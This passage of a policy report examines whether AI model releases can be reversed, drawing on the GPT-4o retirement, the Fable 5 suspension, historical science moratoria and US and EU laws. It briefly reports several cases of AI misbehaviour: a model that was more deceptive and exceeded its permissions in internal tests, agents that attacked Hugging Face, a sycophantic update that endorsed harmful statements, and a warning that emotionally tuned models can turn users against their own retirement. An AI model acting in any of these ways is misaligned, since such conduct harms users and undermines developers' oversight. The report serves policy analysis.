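Users resisted mainly because they had built their work around the model or regarded it as a companion, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026). Taking away users' choice turned individual complaints into a protest about fairness. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 posts from the campaign and found that users also disputed whether the newer models were adequate replacements. The posts all carried the campaign's hashtag, so they show why people objected but not how many ordinary users agreed. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety problem in itself.

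OpenAI eventually succeeded in retiring GPT-4o, but this was an easy case because it had few remaining users and newer models were ready to replace it. The retirement was also not a recall because, as Wu notes, developers could still use a November 2024 version through OpenAI's API.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order did not restrict Americans, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

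The dispute had begun the evening before, when Amazon told officials its researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes hours of failed attempts on Friday to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government had given the company 90 minutes to act and no details of the threat. David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI adviser, said Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune (2026). Users lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived.

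The suspension applied worldwide. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (State of AI, 2026), a trade publication article, reports that services reselling the model, including Amazon's cloud platform and GitHub Copilot, lost it at once. Mythos 5 came back first, for over 100 American companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after its suspension. Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also caused more harmless requests to be blocked.

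Anthropic probably had the stronger argument about this technique. In its tests, several weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government had overreacted. But an unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for being overconfident. Anthropic was also judging its own product, and the government never published its evidence.

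Even a mistaken suspension can be a fairly small loss, because the developer can reverse it. In the earlier invented example, a year of early access was worth 10 units, so 19 days without the model would lose about half a unit. If misuse would cause 2 units of harm a month, a correct suspension would prevent about 1.25 units, and suspending is worthwhile if the alarm is at least 42% likely to be right. If the alarm concerns a single disaster that would cause 100 units of harm during those 19 days, a chance of about half a percent is enough. Anthropic objected that withdrawing models over such narrow findings would halt nearly all new releases. That objection is strong where the likely harm is modest, but weak where it could be catastrophic.

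The case also shows a problem with letting the developer decide when to withdraw a model. The company that releases a model is likely to be the one most optimistic about its safety, and it also decides whether the evidence is bad enough to withdraw it. Rivals could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on what evidence requires a suspension. Anthropic has begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating ways around a model's safeguards. The scale would be based on how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

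### Stopping before release

OpenAI avoided this difficulty with GPT-6.1 Astra by stopping before it released the model to the public. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its permissions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company had to choose between making the model more persistent and ensuring it did nothing unauthorised.

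No customer had built anything on the model, and OpenAI can still release it if the faults can be fixed. But stopping early depends on tests that find the fault, and OpenAI's tests did not find the one in the GPT-4o update.

### What withdrawal leaves behind

Withdrawing a model does not take back what it has already given people. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o endorsed harmful statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, and some users may have acted on its replies. Suppose 100 million people had used it each day, and one in a million of them had made a serious mistake on its advice. That would be 400 people in the four days before the rollback finished, and the rollback would not have helped them.

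Users also keep their knowledge of any software flaws the model found for them, and competitors keep the answers they collected for distillation. But hosted access gives the developer records to search afterwards. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, so it could look for misuse after the suspension and warn the victims.

Businesses lose more from a model's withdrawal the longer they have relied on it. In *Total Recall*, Forrester judged that the Fable 5 suspension probably did little damage to companies because most had not yet built the model into their products. It warned that a later suspension might come longer after launch, and advised companies to test substitutes in advance.

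This can make a hosted release irreversible in practice. Take the earlier model whose misuse causes 2 units of harm a month for fifty months, and suppose that withdrawing it causes customers 3 units of harm for every month they have used it. After *t* months, withdrawal prevents 100 − 2*t* units of harm and causes 3*t*. Withdrawal is therefore worthwhile only for the first 20 months, although the developer could still switch the model off in an afternoon after that. If customers keep a tested substitute ready and lose only 0.5 units for each month of use, withdrawal remains worthwhile for 40 months.

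Rivals may also have launched their own models in response. A developer that then withdraws its model loses customers to them while much of the harm continues. Each company could withdraw, but none wants to go first, so a joint decision may be as useful for withdrawing models as for releasing them.

### Many small steps

The economist Alfred Kahn described a related problem in his 1966 article *The Tyranny of Small Decisions*. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, the one dependable way to reach the town in bad weather. In good weather, people preferred to drive, fly or take the bus. Each choice was small and easy to change next time, but together they left the railway without enough income, and the service ended. Travellers might have paid to keep it if anyone had asked them to decide on the railway as a whole.

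*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, makes a similar argument about AI. As AI systems replace people in the economy, culture and government, those institutions may need people less and so respond to them less, even if no single step looks dangerous. The argument depends on how much institutions serve people because they need their work, and on how well laws and elections would protect people's influence if that work were no longer needed. Nobody has measured either, so the argument is a reason to be watchful rather than a forecast.

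The GPT-4o update is a small example of how changes can accumulate into a problem. OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and thinks that together they weakened the part of training that had kept flattery in check. It could undo them all at once because it still had the previous version, but a company that has replaced its staff with AI can't restore its old workforce in the same way.

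Suppose an insurance company hands a hosted model 2% of the claims work its staff still do after each monthly update, and could return to fully manual work as long as staff did at least half. Staff would do 50.3% of the work after 34 updates and 49.3% after the 35th, too little to return to manual work. The 35th update is no more dangerous than the others, so a test applied to each update separately would approve all of them.

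This is a weakness of a rule that judges each action separately, but requiring a vote on every update wouldn't fix it, because voters would see the same 2% each time. At the earlier figure of 1 unit of delay and lost competition per vote, voting on every update would also add up to 35 units over about three years, compared with 3 units for a yearly review.

A yearly review could look at the total instead, including how much work staff can still do by hand and how quickly customers could switch models. Reviewers would have to act before the threshold, because the staff's share of the work would shrink by about 22% between reviews, and a share below about 64% at one review could fall below half before the next. They should also compare each year with a fixed starting point, since every change would look modest next to the previous year alone.

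Periodic review by developers alone would miss much of customers' dependence on a model, because that dependence builds up among the customers and a developer may not know its extent. Periodic review also works only for gradual change. A company could publish a model's weights the day after one review, and by the next it would be too late to withdraw them, so publishing weights still needs approval beforehand.

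### When a hosted release stays recallable

A developer can withdraw a hosted model only if every copy of the weights is on servers that it can quickly shut down or have shut down. That includes copies on its cloud partners' servers, which may need separate arrangements. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic restored the model on its own services first and on three partners' platforms later.

Before any dispute starts, someone must also have the authority to order a withdrawal and know what evidence requires it. The developer should keep the previous version ready to run, as OpenAI did in April 2025, and customers need a substitute they have tried. A partial withdrawal can make the decision easier. After Fable 5 returned, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request, Anthropic sent it to an older model, so customers didn't lose the service entirely.

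If a model could do most of its damage in the three days OpenAI took to start its rollback, withdrawing it would still come too late, so the developer has to test it before release or with a few closely watched users.

Developers can check the other conditions by practising a withdrawal. They could switch a model off for an hour at an announced time, move customers to the substitute, and measure how long the move takes and what breaks. If even an hour's outage seems too disruptive, customers depend on the model too much for an emergency withdrawal to be reliable.

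## How have other sciences handled steps they could not take back?

Nobody can practise taking back something that has already spread, the way a developer can practise withdrawing a hosted model. Physicists and biologists have faced this problem several times since the 1930s, first with dangerous knowledge and later with living organisms. They tried private pacts, advisory boards and law, and the success of these measures depended heavily on whether everyone able to take the step took part.

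### Nuclear fission, 1939–1940

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi persecution to England, feared from 1933 that a nuclear chain reaction could power a bomb. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other, because anything published would also reach Germany. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found scientific secrecy alien.

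The question became urgent when news of uranium fission spread in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible only if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. Only two groups were running experiments to find out whether it did, one at Columbia University in New York, where Szilard and Enrico Fermi worked, and the other led by Frédéric Joliot in Paris.

On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Joliot. In Szilard's recollection, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that nobody publish if the experiments did find neutrons. In Weart's account, he wrote only that steps against publication might be needed, and that he would send a telegram if his colleagues agreed on any. Weeks passed without a telegram, so the French assumed he had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

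At Columbia, Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept the majority's view after Szilard and Edward Teller argued for secrecy. He asked the journal *Physical Review* to hold the group's papers. Szilard's circle then proposed a wider arrangement in which researchers would still send papers to journals, to record who had made each discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Niels Bohr, two prominent British physicists and a competing group in Washington agreed to cooperate.

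Joliot refused in early April. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's 1945 account of the bomb project, attributes his refusal to a single published letter. Weart found several reasons. Joliot believed in open science, and his group doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact, which only two refugees seemed to be promoting. If others published first, the French might lose funding for nuclear power. They thought a bomb was many years away, and that private copies would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A press release had also wrongly credited the Washington group with the French group's discovery.

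One refusal was enough because a published result reaches every reader, including people outside the pact. After the French published, the Americans protected very little by staying silent and risked losing credit for their own work. Szilard argued that Joliot would have to give in if the Americans kept their results from him, but this was a weak threat because Joliot's group could make the same measurements itself. George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist whom Fermi had asked to settle the matter, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Americans published their papers.

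On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. Weart thinks Szilard's plan came "within an inch of success". That may overstate it, since *Nuclear Fission* (1986) describes the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge at the time. A complete pact would probably have delayed the British and German programmes without preventing them.

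### The second attempt

Szilard tried again to keep research secret, this time with more specific results. In February 1940 he withheld his own calculations showing that a nuclear reactor would probably work. He also suggested paying young physicists who gave up publications, because they still needed to build their reputations. The government committee on uranium left censorship to the scientists.

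That spring, Fermi's group found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Pegram asked Fermi to keep the result secret, and he did. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

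In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium, an element that can fuel a bomb. They had not seen the connection with fission. After protests from as far away as Britain, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin wrote to journal editors and proposed that they send fission papers to his committee before printing them. The committee approved harmless papers and circulated sensitive ones to a few researchers, and Breit expected to publish those later with their original dates. Although it had no legal power, the committee controlled the publication of American fission research within weeks.

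Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because the war had already stopped British, French and German physicists from publishing. He also needed the agreement of only a few editors, who could stop a paper even when its authors saw no danger in it. Authors whose papers were withheld kept credit for their discoveries. But the system depended on wartime feeling. Ernest Lawrence, head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed it six months earlier.

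### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and insert it into bacteria. Nobody could undo the escape of an altered organism. The usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, so an escaped strain might multiply and spread its new genes.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, or link the DNA of animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The pause would last until researchers had evaluated the hazards or found ways to prevent the organisms' spread. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the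 pause would hold back worthwhile experiments.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested the moratorium but all observed it. The moratorium's sponsors had advantages that Szilard lacked. They included leading researchers doing the work themselves, such as Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, and they proposed an international meeting within months to decide what to do next.

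That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with about 150 scientists, several lawyers and 16 journalists. The participants agreed, though not unanimously, to resume most of the research. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

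| Estimated risk | Kind of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New combinations unlikely to cause disease or ecological change | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
| Moderate | A significant chance of disease or ecological disruption | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes inside, weakened bacteria |
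| High | Disease or disruption could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

The participants still wanted scientists to defer experiments that no available containment could make safe. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. Volume matters because more bacteria would survive a larger spill. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued binding guidelines for the research it funded, which required some experiments to use bacteria of which only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. If a dense culture holds a billion bacteria per millilitre, a 10-millilitre spill would leave about 100 survivors, and a 10-litre spill about 100,000.

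NIH funded most of this research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding money, and Congress passed no law. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and NIH could amend the rules. MIRI, an AI research institute, notes that people sometimes cite Asilomar as a case of scientists heading off a danger early. Asilomar is good evidence that competing researchers can pause together, but it gives little evidence that such a pause prevents disaster, because there was probably no disaster to prevent. Researchers also gave up little, since the pause lasted seven months and covered a narrow list of experiments.

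### The H5N1 papers, 2011–2013

In late 2011, two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, submitted papers on altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed over half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review the papers. The board had no legal power to block their publication.

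All 23 members of the biosecurity board recommended that the journals omit details that would help someone recreate the mutant flu viruses (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*). The board also feared that full publication would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely (Butler and Ledford, 2012, *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*). The journals agreed to omit the details, but *Science* insisted that the government first write a plan for sharing them with scientists who needed them.

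The government never created such a system. In February 2012, 22 scientists and health officials meeting at the World Health Organization called for full publication. In March the board reviewed revised papers and reversed itself, voting unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would directly enable misuse, and that surveillance was too slow to use the information.

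One member, Ken Berns, gave Holtcamp a more practical explanation: the board "couldn't make redaction work" because no agency would pass the details to those who needed them. Redaction is close to a gated release, and this one failed because nobody had set up a system for granting access. The board had also become involved only after the teams had finished their experiments and written the papers. It reversed its December advice in March, and the publication that followed in May and June was irreversible.

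In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause in work that made the virus more transmissible, which they later extended to a year. They ended it in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2013) on the grounds that some countries had met its aims, but told scientists in the United States to wait for their government's decision. The pause held, but the researchers who wanted to resume the work also judged when it was safe to do so.

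The American government then spent more than a decade working out which experiments need review before they start. Its 2012 policy listed 15 pathogens and toxins and seven worrying effects. In 2016 the board proposed asking instead whether an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce a pathogen both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Some researchers objected that nobody can know an experiment's result in advance. Epstein replies that waiting for the result would be too late.

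A good definition was not enough. The health department reviewed only four proposals in about seven years under rules based on this definition. Yet in a survey, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said their institutions did research that might fall under those rules. Epstein concludes that either the respondents misunderstood the definition or the reviewers missed most of the research. The rules also left out privately funded work. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, a US health agency, describes a replacement approved in July 2026 that bans federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind. Cobb (2026) says in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that research is judged by its potential consequences under the new policy.

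### Contained use and deliberate release

European Union law regulates genetically modified organisms differently inside and outside containment. One directive covers the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms and, much as at Asilomar, matches precautions to four classes of risk. Laboratories notify their national authority and need consent in advance for the riskier classes. Another directive, adopted in 2001, covers deliberate release, the introduction of a modified organism into the environment without specific containment measures. Every such release needs prior consent, and developers should reduce containment and increase scale step by step, moving on only when the evidence from earlier steps supports it.

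More governments also get a say when a step has wider reach. The country hosting a field trial of a modified crop decides whether to allow it, after other member states have had a chance to comment. If a company wants to sell the crop across the EU, any member state can object, and an unresolved objection moves the decision to the European level. This has made approval very slow. For many years European farmers grew only one modified crop commercially, a type of maize. Supporters of the technology blame politics more than evidence for the delays, and the case suggests that approval can stall when many parties can block a step.

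Gene drives strain the step-by-step approach. A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to use drives against mosquitoes that carry malaria. If a fraction *p* of the gene copies in a population carry a perfect drive, mating is random and the drive does its carriers no harm, the fraction after *n* generations is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(2^*n*).

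Starting from 1%, the drive reaches about 92% in eight generations, while an ordinary neutral gene would stay near 1%.

In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the evidence did not yet support releasing gene-drive organisms. They recommended moving in phases from the laboratory to controlled field trials, then to staged release and monitoring. But a small trial of a self-spreading drive can become a full release if a few insects escape. Staged trials therefore depend on containment at each stage, which is why some researchers are designing drives that die out after several generations.

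### Mirror-image bacteria

Thirty-eight scientists warned in the journal *Science* in December 2024 against creating mirror-image bacteria, whose proteins would consist of right-handed building blocks instead of the left-handed ones in existing organisms. Immune systems and the viruses that normally attack bacteria might not recognise them, so they could spread widely, and nobody would know how to remove them.

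The scientists recommended that nobody create a mirror-image bacterium, and that funders not support attempts to do so, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. They did not oppose research on individual mirror-image molecules, which may make useful drugs and cannot reproduce. They would therefore stop just short of making something that could spread by itself. They expected the technology to be at least a decade away, so holding off gives up little. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been trying to build a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks.

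In 1935 Szilard predicted that action against dangerous physics would seem premature to many people until it was too late. The warning about mirror bacteria is an attempt to act early, before companies or governments have invested much in the outcome. No one knows whether it will still be heeded if a laboratory gets close to creating them.

### How far the comparison holds

Hosted access to a model resembles contained use, releasing its weights resembles deliberate release, and theft of the weights resembles a laboratory escape. The comparison is imperfect because bacteria multiply without help, while people have to copy weights. But weakened bacteria usually die outside the laboratory and many crops do poorly without farmers, whereas a stored model does not die out.

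Copying a model's weights is also much faster than building a weapon from published physics. A physicist who read Joliot's paper in 1939 still needed uranium, a laboratory and an enormous industrial programme to build a bomb, and the first one exploded six years later. Someone who downloads a model's weights has the finished model the same day.

Szilard failed even though he could reach nearly everyone who mattered by letter and telegram. Few companies can train a frontier model, but they work in rival countries. They lack the common funder that most American DNA researchers had, and no editor sees their releases first. Outsiders can also undermine an agreement. Bostrom and colleagues write that probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, when staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it to open nuclear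 policy to public scrutiny.

The biggest difference between these cases and AI may be money. The techniques discussed at Asilomar had no practical applications yet, so scientists who paused lost time and some credit. Breit could offset much of a similar loss for physicists by promising to record a paper's original date. AI companies lose customers when they wait, and recording the date of a withheld model would not bring those customers back. Joliot had much less money at stake, but fear for his funding still influenced his decision to publish.

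## Do current laws and company policies treat irreversible steps differently?

Laws, safety policies and a few agreements constrain AI companies' releases. As of December 2026, most of these rules imposed much the same duties whether or not a developer could withdraw its model. None required rival developers to decide jointly before one of them published model weights.

### Which models the rules cover

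The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that California has a law on frontier models, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois legislators have passed a similar bill.

Members of Congress introduced two bills in July 2026, just after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would regulate frontier developers nationwide. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. The White House also has a testing framework.

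| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Strictest duties for models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 training operations |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Models above 10^26 operations, with most duties on companies earning over $500 million a year |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as California |
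| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for companies that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million the year before |
| White House framework | Voluntary | Closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks |

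An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. Counting operations is a convenient way to pick out large models, but the count is the same whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights.

Counting training operations can also miss capable models that took less compute to train. Suppose a leading model takes 3 × 10^26 operations, and a rival uses distillation to come close with 6 × 10^25. The rival would be above the European threshold but below the American ones. The official in charge of the FRONTIER Act could raise its threshold but not lower it, so the law couldn't adapt if dangerous models came to need less compute.

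The American rules cover internal use as well as public release. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and the FRONTIER Act would require much the same every three months. This matters because agents can damage outside systems before a company releases anything.

### Publishing weights as an ordinary modification

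The FRONTIER Act treats publishing a model's weights like much smaller steps. It lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", along with adding a feature or letting customers train a model further. If such a change calls for a new risk assessment, the developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and catastrophic risks, but may do so on the same day as the change.

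That timing is reasonable for a new feature in a hosted model, because the developer can remove the feature if the report reveals a problem. If the developer publishes weights, people may download them before any official has read the report. The bill gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications. These criteria would determine which changes need a report but would not make the report due earlier.

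Gated release might not trigger the reporting duty. Under the bill, giving a model to others mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as "deploying" it. A company could therefore send weights to 1,000 researchers for evaluation without publishing a report. Yet if each researcher had a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights, a leak would be more likely than not.

The bill's standard for acceptable risk also leaves out the value of waiting. Licensed outside organisations would judge whether the largest companies' safety measures ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model in the earlier worked example had expected benefits of 42 units and an expected harm of 20, so it would pass, even though publishing it at once was worth 22 units and waiting a year to learn whether it was harmful was worth 32.

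The bill is stricter about information available elsewhere. A developer can ignore the risk from information that is already public in a similar form, unless the only public source is another AI model. This would weaken the argument that releasing one open-weight model justifies releasing the next. A developer might still make that argument, because another clause counts help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available".

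European law distinguishes more clearly between open and closed models. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. Developers of any model that poses systemic risk must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. They must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that they will reach it.

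The Act's preamble explains that this notice is especially important when a developer plans an open-source release, because compliance may be harder to ensure after the release. This is a good reason for early notice, and training often takes long enough for the notice to arrive before the release. However, a developer that plans to keep its model closed has the same duty.

A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the Act. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code encourages safeguards and clear documentation before release because open-weight models are hard to monitor afterward. Companies that sign the code also agree to protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them.

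The code exempts a signatory from this security commitment if its model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption is sensible, since a thief would gain little, but one company's decision to publish its weights can therefore reduce the precautions other companies must take.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services also apply to both open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, the rules mainly concern content, intellectual property and users' rights. The laws in the table don't restrict publishing training techniques either, although a technique can't be taken back once rivals have read it.

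### Powers to stop a model

The European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a developer that refuses. The EU AI Act defines recall of an AI system as a measure that aims to return the system to its provider or disable its use. A company that hosts a model can disable it, but one that has published the weights cannot ensure that every copy is returned or disabled.

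California has no equivalent power and relies on disclosure, incident reports and fines. New York's legislature voted to prohibit the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments replaced the prohibition with disclosure rules similar to California's.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could issue a provisional order for 45 days and then a final order for 90, which could stop a release for up to 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding.

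The Secretary could limit an order to particular ways of providing access, for example by forbidding a company to publish its weights while leaving its hosted service running. That flexibility makes the order the most useful power in these laws and bills for dealing with irreversible releases. But the Secretary would have to learn of a planned release in time, and the bill doesn't require developers to give notice before they publish.

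It is also unclear whether a model that might cause a disaster years later would count as an imminent risk. A court might decide that it does, because the bill defines "imminent" broadly, as a risk that is present or impending. The Secretary would have to keep renewing the order, and the developer could publish the model during any gap. If each renewal had a 90% chance of going ahead, an order would have only a 66% chance of surviving four renewals, or about a year.

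After a developer publishes a model, an order would still apply to modified versions of it and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly acted together with them. A hosting partner might have to stop offering the model, but the order would not bind a stranger running a downloaded copy alone. Penalties of up to $10 million a day and prison sentences of up to ten years therefore give the government much more influence over a developer before it publishes than over the people who hold copies afterwards.

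The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. These requirements would be an improvement, since Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 after a government order whose evidence the public never saw. However, the Secretary could still act without advance notice in an emergency.

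The AI Kill Switch Act would have the Department of Homeland Security require companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems. The department could also order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. A developer can't shut down every copy of a model after publishing its weights, so under a strict reading the Act would prevent developers from publishing them.

The coverage test makes this much less likely in practice. A new model has no earnings from the previous year, so the bill would not cover it on the day its developer published the weights. The bill would also not cover incidents during structured testing, and Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began during such testing.

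Neither bill had become law by early December. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. The original bill would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Transformer described a complaint that the override would take effect before the federal rules were ready.

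Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text. Bills not passed before the new Congress begins in January must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

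### Testing only closed models

The White House framework exempts open models, which developers can't recall after release. It grew out of an executive order on testing advanced models before release, which President Trump signed in June 2026. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. The exemption applies to all open models, including American ones, and the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

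These details come from people who attended briefings. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the document. Companies that weren't at the briefings therefore can't check exactly where the line falls, for example whether a gated release counts as open.

A voluntary framework depends on developers' cooperation, which is a practical reason for leaving out Chinese companies. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that such a framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) makes the same point. But this doesn't explain why the framework also leaves out open models from American companies that are willing to cooperate.

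For a given capability, testing before release is more valuable if the developer intends to publish the weights, because the developer can't withdraw the model if a later test finds a problem. The framework exempts open-weight models, but that may soon change. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told industry executives in August that they were considering extending the framework to these models.

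### What companies require of themselves

The main company policies base their requirements on what a model can do, which is a better measure of danger than the computing power used to train it. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before releasing a model with "High" capability, and also while developing one with "Critical" capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly sets critical capability levels, and calls for stronger protection of the weights of more dangerous models because anyone who obtains the weights may be able to remove the safeguards.

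These policies treat escaped weights mainly as a security problem. They provide less guidance on publishing weights deliberately, which Anthropic avoids and OpenAI and Google do only for less capable models.

The policies also depend partly on what rivals do. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, dropped an earlier promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

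Such conditions are understandable when rivals may soon publish a substitute, but they let the least cautious company weaken everyone else's rules without consulting them.

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework is more directly relevant to publishing weights, because Meta was then releasing its best models openly. Under the framework, Meta would stop developing a model with "critical" risk and would not release one with "high" risk. A model reaches the critical level only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so it could fall below that level if another company had a comparable model.

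The framework doesn't require Meta to disclose its assessments. Özcan and colleagues found that Meta released the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against the framework. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether Meta had followed its own rule. Mistral, a French company that also publishes weights, had issued guidance on filtering users' inputs but no plan for testing its models for dangerous capabilities.

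In China, the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI mentioned at the start gives developers of open-weight models a way to assess their own releases but no say in other developers' releases.

### Agreements among rivals

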